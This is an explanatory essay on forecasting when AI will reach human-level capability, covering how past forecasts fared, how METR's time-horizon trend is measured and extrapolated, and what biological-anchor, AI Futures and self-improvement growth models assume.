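*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, underestimated AI companies' earnings and overestimated the pace of progress towards AGI. It had the largest AI company earning an annualised $38bn in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65bn. According to an opinion article in Observer (2026), its authors found in February 2026 that progress had run at about two-thirds of the scenario's pace. Todd cites a later estimate by the group, which put the figure at 70% to 90%. If the pace stayed constant, an event that the scenario places at the end of 2027 would arrive in spring 2029 on the first estimate, and between spring 2028 and spring 2029 on the second. These dates are only a rough guide, because the scenario depends on progress accelerating.

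*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) explains that 2027 was the group's *mode*, the single most likely year for AGI to arrive, and that several newspapers had wrongly compared it with later medians. Observer says the group has pushed the likely arrival back to between 2029 and 2032, which wrongly suggests that it had previously expected AGI in 2027.

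The most likely year in a forecast (the mode) can be far from the median year. On a lognormal curve, the mode is the median wait multiplied by e^(−σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms of the waits. The lognormal curve in the worked example above has a median wait of 24 years from 2023 and a σ of 1.40, so its mode comes after 24 × 0.14 = 3.4 years, in 2026. A forecaster with that curve would name 2026 as the most likely single year for HLMI and still give it an even chance of arriving after 2047.

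The two main authors' median forecasts for AGI moved later, but by less than the headlines suggested. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median went from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Eli Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035. Lee reports that in April 2026 both brought forward their medians for an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder, by about a year and a half. They had concluded that time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months rather than every 5.5.

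Some company leaders plainly expected progress too soon. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, Elon Musk predicted in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in January 2025 that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, a forecast that still has a year to run. Todd thinks the leaders were only slightly too optimistic on the whole. His rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months took six to eighteen months.

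Forecasts of the wider economy were about right. Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and it hasn't. This was easy to get right because national economies rarely change much in 18 months. Observer objects that the damage has already begun for entry-level workers, citing an unemployment rate of 5.7% among recent American graduates at the end of 2025, compared with 4.4% among workers overall. Those figures don't show how much of the difference AI caused.

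Sceptics can claim successes too. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counts sixteen of his seventeen high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. He reports, for example, that AI agents did not become reliable and that no system solved more than four of the tasks he had devised with Miles Brundage. His score is compatible with Todd's findings because the two men chose different questions. Someone who predicts that difficult things won't happen within a year will usually be right, even when progress is fast.

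### What makes a forecast gradable

To grade a forecast, people need to know what event it predicts, what threshold the event must meet, when the deadline is, and what evidence will determine whether the forecast came true. To check calibration, they also need a probability.

The investor Nathan Benaich's annual State of AI Report is unusual in publishing predictions and grading them a year later. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists 69 graded predictions since 2018, of which 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if a partial counts as half. Readers can't tell whether 48% is good without probabilities for the predictions, because it would be an excellent rate for long shots but a poor one for near-certainties.

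Numerical thresholds make the grading more informative. In 2025 the report predicted that a major retailer would make more than 5% of its online sales through AI agents and that advertising spending on agents would reach $5bn. Some people started shopping through agents, but Benaich's team couldn't establish either figure and recorded a miss. A vaguer prediction that agentic shopping would "take off" might have been marked correct. In 2018 the team predicted that deep learning would continue to "dominate the discussion". A year later it marked this partly right and admitted that it wasn't clear how to evaluate the prediction.

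A forecast's threshold is useful only if the grader applies it. In 2021 the team predicted that a small model would match the best accuracy on an image-recognition test, 90.88%, with a tenth of the record-holder's 2.44 billion parameters. The team recorded a hit even though the closest model missed both targets, scoring 89.53% with 475 million parameters, about a fifth of the record-holder's total. According to Lee, the 2026 report grades predictions with several conditions against all of them, not just the easiest. This stricter rule may partly explain why only two of the ten predictions from 2025 were hits.

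The last of the nine predictions in the 2026 report reads, in full, "AGI 2027." The other eight describe events, such as Visa or Mastercard making a rule on who is liable for purchases by AI agents. Lee argues that the AGI prediction is the only one that can't be graded, because it doesn't define AGI. It may have been true before Benaich published it if AGI is defined as loosely as in the Cybernews poll, but it will almost certainly fail if AGI means HLMI, which would require robots that can do jobs such as wiring houses. Lee allows that Benaich may have meant the prediction as a flourish for the report's tenth anniversary, and that leaving AGI undefined could be more honest than choosing a definition that settles the answer in advance.

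In *The State of AI Report 2026*, Benaich gives reasons to expect rapid progress, including that scores on benchmarks designed to last for years are approaching their ceilings within months. But he says nobody has yet demonstrated sustained, fully autonomous self-improvement, and he doesn't explain how much of this AGI would require.

Forecasters can also avoid having to define an outcome by asking how people will judge it. The 2022 tournament asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. That is easy to grade, but a forecaster has to predict Bostrom's standards as well as the technology. LEAP asked its members what share of the panel would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of progress by the end of 2030. *Introducing LEAP* presented the average answer for the rapid scenario as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting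 Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) correctly objects that the expected share of the panel is different from the probability of rapid progress. A member could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid.

### From benchmarks to HLMI

Forecasters who underestimated progress on benchmarks may also have set their dates for HLMI too late. Lifland wrote in July 2022 that he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated" progress on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, and MMLU, a set of exam questions. He moved his median for transformative AI from 2060 to about 2050. Three years later, LEAP's members underestimated progress on harder tests. If they did so because they expected a return to slower progress, the same expectation probably makes their HLMI dates too late.

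The survey medians for HLMI have also moved earlier in each of the three surveys since 2016. A long run of changes in one direction suggests that forecasters are reacting too slowly to evidence, because if they used it well, they shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. But three changes are not a long run, and most of the movement came from one of them. Such a run can also end, as it did when Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 in late 2022, then back to the end of 2030 during 2025 and January 2026. Much of the move to a later date came while AI was beating the panel's forecasts on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro.

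The five questions in the table also provide less evidence than they appear to, because their forecast errors are correlated. The same improvements in reasoning models raised scores in mathematics and programming, and better programming helped to raise revenue. If each forecast were equally likely to be too fast or too slow, the chance of all five being too slow would be 1 in 32 with independent errors, but higher with correlated ones. When every pair of *n* errors has correlation ρ, their average carries as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent errors. For five questions and an illustrative correlation of 0.8, that is about 1.2 independent errors.

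The choice of tasks is another problem, because people build benchmarks around work that a computer can check, and companies can more easily train models on such work. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* reports that many in the industry hoped training on mathematics and coding would also make models better at messier work, but that during 2025 it became apparent this wasn't really happening. The State of AI Report's predictions for the same period were about messier things, and the misses included agents' share of retail sales and a generative video game topping the charts on Twitch, a streaming site. Those forecasts were too fast, and a reviewer who scored only them would conclude that people overestimate AI.

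Adjusting an HLMI forecast for the error in a single earlier forecast can produce almost any date, depending on which error is chosen. Todd expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% in about five years, but they reached 94% in 13 months, roughly four and a half times as fast. The December 2024 survey put HLMI 18 years away, and dividing that by four and a half would move it to the end of 2028. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred, so correcting for its error would make the date later.

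HLMI also differs from a high benchmark score because its date depends on whichever task machines master last, whereas a model can score 94% on a test while failing the hardest problems. Suppose a forecaster expects machines to prove theorems by 2035, run a software project by 2040 and wire a house by 2055. If the first two happen in 2026 and 2028, those forecasts were nine and twelve years too late, but her date for HLMI is still 2055 unless the same advances also help with electrical work. They might, for example if AI researchers used them to build better robots.

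The benchmark errors therefore justify giving more probability to early dates for work that computers can check, but only a little more to early dates for HLMI. Forecasts of the tasks that people expect machines to master last would be better evidence about HLMI, but very few of those forecast dates have arrived.

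## What measured trends in AI performance can and cannot show

Many forecasts that machine intelligence will arrive soon extrapolate a single trend, the growth of METR's *time horizon* (the length of task that a model can complete). Published estimates of its doubling time range from about three to seven months, but this difference changes the projected dates by only a few years. Forecasters who disagree by decades must also disagree about whether the trend will last, or about whether a machine that completes very long test tasks could do everything that people do.

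### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take a person between about a second and 30 hours. One three-second task is to pick out the shell script from a list of four files. A task of just under an hour is to write a program that converts data into another format, working out the rules from examples alone. An eight-hour task is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of thirty.

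The calculation has five steps:

1. METR pays skilled people to attempt the tasks and times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which a single very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary mean. For 21 of the original tasks, METR's researchers estimated the time instead.
2. Each model attempts each task about eight times (six in more recent tests). METR marks every attempt as a success or a failure.
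3. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results, which gives the model's chance of success on a task of any length.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%.
5. METR plots the horizons on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates. The slope of a straight line through the points gives the doubling time.

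The logistic curve is p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)). Here t is the length of the task, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) converts any number into a probability. METR fits h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, the difference between the logarithms is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. A larger β makes the curve steeper, which brings the 80% horizon closer to the 50% horizon.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's running record of results, corrects some common misreadings. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works for two hours, because models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another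 third and had mixed results on the rest.

### How fast the horizon is growing

In 2019 GPT-2 had a 50% horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3 reached 110 minutes in April 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 49 minutes later that year, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later with a horizon of about 12 hours, as Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

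The doubling time depends on which models METR includes. In January METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on an enlarged set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and found faster growth than Kwa and colleagues had. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, is METR's latest update and adds much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the update's doubling time as 3.6 months, citing the news site The Information.

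| Estimate | Models included | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days (95% interval 166–240) |
| Kwa and colleagues, March 2025 | 2024 | 143 days |
| METR, January 2026 | 2019–2025 | 196 days |
| METR, January 2026 | 2023–2025 | 131 days |
| METR, January 2026 | 2024–2025 | 89 days |
| METR, November 2026 | recent models | about 110 days |

A trend measured over a short window reflects a real change of pace sooner, but a few unusual models can distort it. METR also published the 89-day figure before March 2026, when it corrected a modelling mistake that had affected its measurements.

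Faisal reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. That is well beyond what Cotra, who now works at METR, expected in January 2026. Her median forecast was that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person 24 hours, and she gave only a 20% chance that this length would exceed about 40 hours.

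Part of the acceleration could come from the scale itself. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Two-minute tasks were almost as hard for models as 30-minute tasks, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose at a nearly constant rate. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon than from 30 minutes to five hours.

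This can't explain the most recent growth, because the leading models had already passed 30 minutes by 2025. The rise from o3's 110 minutes to Opus 4.6's 12 hours took about ten months, a doubling every 3.7 months. That figure is uncertain, because METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the lower end, the doubling time would be six and a half months, close to the old trend.

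### Extending the trend

Suppose the horizon was 16 hours in May 2026 and keeps doubling at a constant rate. It would then reach a work-year of 2,000 hours after about 7 doublings, since log₂(2,000 / 16) ≈ 7.

| Task length | Doublings | At 89 days each | At 4 months each | At 207 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours | 7.0 | 1.7 years (early 2028) | 2.3 years (autumn 2028) | 3.9 years (spring 2030) |
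| 100,000 hours | 12.6 | 3.1 years (mid-2029) | 4.2 years (summer 2030) | 7.1 years (mid-2033) |

A 100,000-hour task is as much work as fifty people do in a year. METR counts only coherent pieces of work that people can't easily divide, so a thousand separate one-hour problems would still be one-hour tasks. A 100,000-hour task would have to resemble a large engineering project in which each part depends on the others. METR could not time one person doing it, because the work would take that person fifty years.

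Even at the slowest doubling time in the table, such tasks would arrive in 2033. If they arrived in 2045, the horizon would have doubled about every eighteen months on average, well over twice the trend's 207 days. Someone who accepts the trend and believes that a 100,000-hour horizon amounts to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) should therefore expect HLMI long before the surveys' medians.

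Starting from the November update makes little difference. If the horizon was 40 hours when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and doubles every four months, it would reach 2,000 hours in summer 2028, a few months earlier than in the table.

### Which measurement errors matter

METR has few long tasks, and its estimates of how long they take people are weak. The January update raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR (2026) described even the enlarged set as "now nearly saturated" in a progress report for February. Cotra adds that METR more often has to guess how long people would take on its longest tasks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, criticises METR for timing a very small and unrepresentative group of people.

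ErnestScribbler (2026) tested the effect of such problems in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. METR ignores failed human attempts, and counting them raises the horizons by 28–47%. If the people METR timed were all faster than average, or all slower, by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all tasks equally shifts the trend line without changing its slope.

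Familiarity with the work makes a larger difference. On a small set of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models performed as their time horizons predict only when task length was measured by the contractors' times. METR therefore compares a model with a new employee rather than an experienced one.

Naam finds an even bigger gap between AI performance on test tasks and on work inside companies. He estimates that AI agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The task lengths projected from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

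| Possible error in the horizon | Factor | Doublings | Time at 4 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's speed | 2.3 | 1.2 | 5 months |
| Full width of the interval for Opus 4.6 | 12 | 3.6 | 15 months |
| Contractors or experienced maintainers | 5–18 | 2.3–4.2 | 9–17 months |
| Benchmark projection or real work at OpenAI | 33 | 5.0 | 20 months |

If these factors stay constant, none of them moves the dates by much more than a year and a half. An error that grows over time is more serious, because it means the doubling time for real work is longer than the one METR measures. Naam argues that the error is growing every month.

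ErnestScribbler identifies another possible error of this kind. METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, in which case its time estimates for long tasks would be lower than the time a typical expert needs. If so, the horizon would be growing faster than METR's trend line shows. METR has not published the data needed to test this.

### Reliability

A model that fails half the time is of limited use unless someone checks its work, so Gary Marcus's claim that AI agents did not become reliable in 2025 is compatible with a fast-rising 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 set a record at the 50% level, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as older models'. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were usually four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

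METR's formula gives a rough idea of what higher reliability would require. If the 80% horizon is five times shorter than the 50% horizon, β is ln 4 / ln 5, or 0.86. The 99% horizon is then e^(ln 99 / 0.86), or about 200, times shorter than the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would therefore reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about five minutes. METR considers its data too thin to measure horizons at such high reliability, so this estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

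A factor of 200 is between seven and eight doublings, which would take about two and a half years at four months per doubling. If horizons at every success rate grew in parallel, 99% reliability on tasks of a given length would come that long after 50% reliability. In the data up to early 2025, horizons did grow in parallel, doubling every 207 days at 50% and every 204 days at 80%.

More recent records of real work look different. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its coding agents complete research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's formula to these figures, with each group of tasks placed at its logarithmic midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours), gives the following horizons:

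| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The curve became flatter because the agents improved a lot on long tasks but, on this fit, still failed many short ones. If both horizons kept growing at these rates, the 50% horizon would reach 100,000 hours in 2033 and the 80% horizon would reach it in about 2055. The choice of success rate therefore moves the date by more than twenty years, whereas on METR's own tasks the choice of doubling time moved it by four.

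The calculation is crude because it uses two success rates for each month, and the 80% horizons fall well outside the range of task lengths used to estimate them. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI also cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved. If the tasks got harder each month, the agents improved faster than the calculation suggests. Still, Naam's more careful analysis of OpenAI's data also finds that the 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

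### Whether long test tasks amount to HLMI

METR chooses self-contained tasks that a computer can score. Witkin notes that they involve no cooperation or competition with other agents, rarely penalize mistakes and seldom require using a limited resource sparingly. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 such features of "messiness" and found that models did worse on the messier ones. Performance improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks, which suggests that messiness lowers performance by another constant factor, but even the messiest tasks in the set were less messy than most jobs.

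The November update tests work that depends more on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI and had its own researchers score the results. They considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. These are only two tasks, and METR would have to repeat them on later models to show how quickly judgement is improving.

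Other tests on real work give similar results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring model training but only 25% of tasks in writing code to run finished models, so the type of work can matter as much as its length.

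In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR applied a similar method to areas outside software, including self-driving and operating a computer. It found similar exponential growth from very different starting levels, though the data were less reliable. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The date of HLMI depends on the slowest of these areas. An area with a horizon a thousand times shorter is ten doublings behind, which is a little over three years if each doubling takes four months, or almost six if each takes 207 days.

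This reasoning works only for areas where the horizon is already growing. METR has no measurements for wiring a house or for most other physical work, so its trend in software tasks is poor evidence about when AI will replace electricians. But steady improvement on those tasks is good evidence about when AI will automate much of programming, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that almost nothing can be learned from METR's chart about whether machines will soon replace knowledge workers.

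### Combining many benchmarks

Individual benchmarks don't stay useful long enough to show a long-term trend. FrontierMath scores reached 94% within about a year of Todd's forecast, and once models score close to 100% on a test, it can no longer show which of them is better. Kwa and colleagues add that designers often select problems because current models fail them. Scores on such a test start artificially low, which makes comparisons with people misleading.

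The choice of benchmark can change the trend as much as the choice of dates. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days for 2024 models on the researchers' own tasks. They suggest that the SWE-bench time estimates may explain the difference, because they assume someone who knows the code well and may understate how long the easier problems take anyone else.

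Epoch addresses saturation with the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives ECI scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A single score hides differences between skills. Astra has a record 170 on mathematics, but its 164 on software engineering trails Fable's 167.

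The highest score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, according to Epoch. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. On that rule, Epoch's rate implies a doubling every 4.3 months and OpenAI's every 3.7 months. These results agree with METR's recent figures, but the agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems because the rule comes from the same models that METR tested.

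The same progress therefore looks steady on Epoch's scale and exponential on METR's. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* explains why neither description is the correct one. Each degree on a thermometer marks the same increase in heat, but no measure of AI capability has equal units like this. Asking when a model will reach a particular score therefore makes much more sense than asking whether AI itself is improving exponentially. If the ECI kept rising by 14 points a year, it would pass 400 by 2045, but nobody knows what a model with that score could do.

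Epoch AI checked whether the pace of progress had changed on several measures and found acceleration in three, mostly in mathematics and programming. It warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way in areas where answers are harder to check.

### Whether the trend will continue

An exponential curve can fit past data well even if performance will eventually reach a ceiling. METR found that an exponential fitted its results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a definite date. It saw no sign of the slowdown in the upper half of an S-curve. But the lower half of an S-curve looks exponential, and METR notes that small differences in the early data would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

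The case for a slowdown therefore depends on what has caused the growth. *METR Time Horizons* argues that the recent tenfold annual growth will probably return to roughly the threefold rate seen before 2024. Companies have relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Reinforcement learning could expand quickly while it used only a small part of the computing budget. Raising its share from 1% to 50%, for example, would expand it fiftyfold with no increase in total spending. After that, it could grow little faster than the budget.

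The article predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, and there is still a year left for it to happen. The November update shows no slowdown so far, since doubling every 3.6 months is almost exactly a tenfold increase each year.

Cost could be another limit. HLMI has to be cheaper than human labour, but METR's horizons don't account for cost. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, 62% more than in September. At that monthly rate, the bill would grow more than 300-fold in a year, which no company could sustain. But better performance may not require such growth. By mid-October more than two-thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once, so a large part of the bill may come from running more tasks rather than harder ones.

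New laws or shortages of chips or power could also slow the trend, and AI's contribution to research could speed it up. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that capabilities at Anthropic had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

A return to the older pace alone would still leave the dates well before 2045. Suppose the horizon doubles every four months until the end of 2027, when it reaches about 500 hours, and then only triples each year. It would pass 100,000 hours in late 2032, a little over two years later than without the slowdown. For it to reach that level only in 2045, each doubling after 2027 would have to take more than two years.

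## What mathematical models of AI progress assume

Unlike forecasters who only extend a trend line, modellers specify the causes of AI progress, estimate how strong each one is and calculate when machines will reach a given level. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 *biological anchors* model calculates when someone will be able to afford enough computing power to train a transformative system. It leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up its own development. The AI Futures Project's model calculates when AI will automate coding and then research, and its dates depend heavily on that speedup.

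### Biological anchors

Cotra, who then worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, wanted a date for *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew how much computation it would take to train such a system, so she made several estimates from biology:

- A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a person spends about 10⁹ seconds (32 years) growing up and learning a profession. Multiplying the two gives 10²⁴ operations, the *lifetime anchor*.
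- The *evolution anchor* counts the operations of every nervous system over about a billion years of evolution, roughly 10⁴¹.
- Three *neural network anchors* start with a network that does about as much computation per second as a brain. Cotra used experience with machine learning to estimate how much training it would need. The versions differ in how long the network must act before it finds out whether it did well.
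- The *genome anchor* is similar, but sets the size of the network by the amount of information in human DNA.

She gave about two-thirds of the weight to the neural network anchors, which fall between the lifetime and evolution estimates.

To turn operations into dates, Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed at a similar rate. She also assumed that the largest training budget would reach $1bn in 2025 and then double every two years, up to about 1% of a large country's GDP. Together these trends give 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.3 doublings a year, so affordable computation grows tenfold every 2.6 years until spending reaches its ceiling. At that rate, underestimating the operations needed by a factor of a thousand makes the date about eight years too early. The lifetime and evolution anchors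 differ by a factor of 10^17, which corresponds to more than forty years.

Her median was about 2050, with roughly a 15% chance by 2036. In 2022 she moved the median to about 2040 and raised the chance by 2036 to 35%. One of her reasons was that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to transform the world, and might need less training than she had assumed. By then companies had trained models using more than 10²⁴ operations. None was transformative, so the lifetime anchor was too low if taken literally.

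### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides AI progress into three stages. In the first, AI automates coding until it reaches the Automated Coder milestone. In the second, it acquires *research taste*, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them, until it becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). In the third, automated researchers improve AI until it far exceeds human ability.

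The model measures capability by *effective compute*, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. People and AI agents together supply coding labour, which helps produce better algorithms. These raise effective compute, and more capable AI then does a larger share of the coding.

The modellers have to decide how capable an Automated Coder must be. They originally used METR's time horizons, and their choice of threshold mattered a great deal. In a reply to readers on the AI Futures Project's blog, Eli Lifland changed Daniel Kokotajlo's settings one at a time until they resembled his own:

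| Settings in April 2026 | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | June 2028 |
| Horizon doubles every 4.5 months, not 4 | October 2028 |
| Required 80% horizon also raised from 1 year to 125 years | December 2029 |
| Lifland's medians | November 2029 |

Two parameters explain nearly all of the difference between the authors' forecasts. Raising the required horizon 125-fold adds seven doublings, which would take 31 months at a constant 4.5 months each but take only 14 months in the model because progress speeds up. Nobody has measured what horizon an Automated Coder needs. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains that Kokotajlo had just lowered his requirement from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

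In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues gave most weight to a different measure, *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assumed that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

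The table keeps the required uplift at 20 and changes the other two inputs. Kokotajlo took 1.04, from an experiment by METR, as roughly the lowest plausible uplift, while staff at Anthropic reported an average of 4 in an April survey.

| Starting uplift | Doubling time | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in August 2026 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.04 in August 2026 | 5 months | spring 2030 |
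| 4 in April 2026 | 3.5 months | early 2027 |

The authors also tried extrapolating company revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that horizons, uplift and revenue all gave him almost the same date, and became slightly more confident. But he had chosen the parameters for all three himself, and the authors admit they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift parameters.

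None of them treats the model's output as a final forecast. Lifland expects coding automation later than the model does, to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. He expects the stages after that earlier than the model does, because it omits AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Brendan Halstead, the third author, lowered the model's chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. Changes to the model can matter as much as new evidence. According to the AI Futures Project, improvements between April and December 2025, mainly in how the model represents research automation, moved the median for full coding automation by three to five years.

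### When feedback makes progress accelerate

A standard equation from the economics of growth shows when AI that improves itself would produce faster and faster progress:

growth rate of software = θ × R^λ × S^(−β)

S is the level of software, R is the research input and θ is the basic productivity of research. The exponent λ measures how much extra research helps. It is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate work and have to wait for one another. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find as software gets better.

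Suppose AI does all the research and research input R rises in proportion to the level of software S. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(λ − β), so each doubling of S multiplies it by 2^(λ − β). Growth accelerates if λ exceeds β and fades if β exceeds λ.

The following figures use λ = 0.5 and software that initially grows at a rate of one doubling a year. Ten doublings improve it about a thousandfold.

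| β | Effect of each doubling on the growth rate | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | × 1.07 | 7.2 years |
| 0.5 | none | 10 years |
| 0.7 | × 0.87 | 21.6 years |

With β = 0.4, the growth rate would in theory become infinite after about fourteen years, though physical limits would prevent that. Even in this self-amplifying case, the first thousandfold improvement takes most of a decade. An "intelligence explosion" within a year would require λ to exceed β by much more, or progress to be much faster at the start.

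Historical data provide little evidence about which case is real. If research input and software have both grown at steady rates, then under the equation, λ/β equals the growth rate of software divided by that of research input. Suppose software efficiency triples every year. If research input doubles every year, λ/β is ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6, and feedback would accelerate progress. If research input quadruples every year, λ/β is about 0.8 and progress would fade. The number of researchers and the computing power they use can easily have growth rates that far apart, and economists have no agreed way of combining them into one measure of research input. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, 2025) puts the ratio anywhere from 0.4 to 3.6.

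The assumption that AI can supply the whole research input is also doubtful, because researchers need computing power for experiments. If labour and experimental computation matter equally, so that R is the square root of their product, and the supply of computation stays fixed, AI raises R only in proportion to the square root of S. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, the exponent falls from 0.1 to 0.25 − 0.4 = −0.15. Each doubling of S then multiplies the growth rate by 0.90, so growth slows instead of accelerating.

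*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to several feedback loops at once. It assigns each step in a loop an *elasticity*, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Whether progress accelerates depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop, so one weak step can cancel several strong ones. The paper's rough calculation suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger. The paper also separates narrow from broad capabilities, since AI might improve quickly at benchmarks of AI research without getting much better at other valuable work. If that happened, a SAR could arrive early and high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) much later.

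Fast progress does not prove that λ exceeds β. As *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out, more productive research can speed up progress without making it self-amplifying. In the equation above, doubling θ doubles the growth rate but leaves λ and β unchanged. Progress can also become self-amplifying before anyone notices it speeding up. The paper adds that companies which share improvements could together make progress self-amplifying even if none could alone. Measurements at a single company would then understate the feedback.

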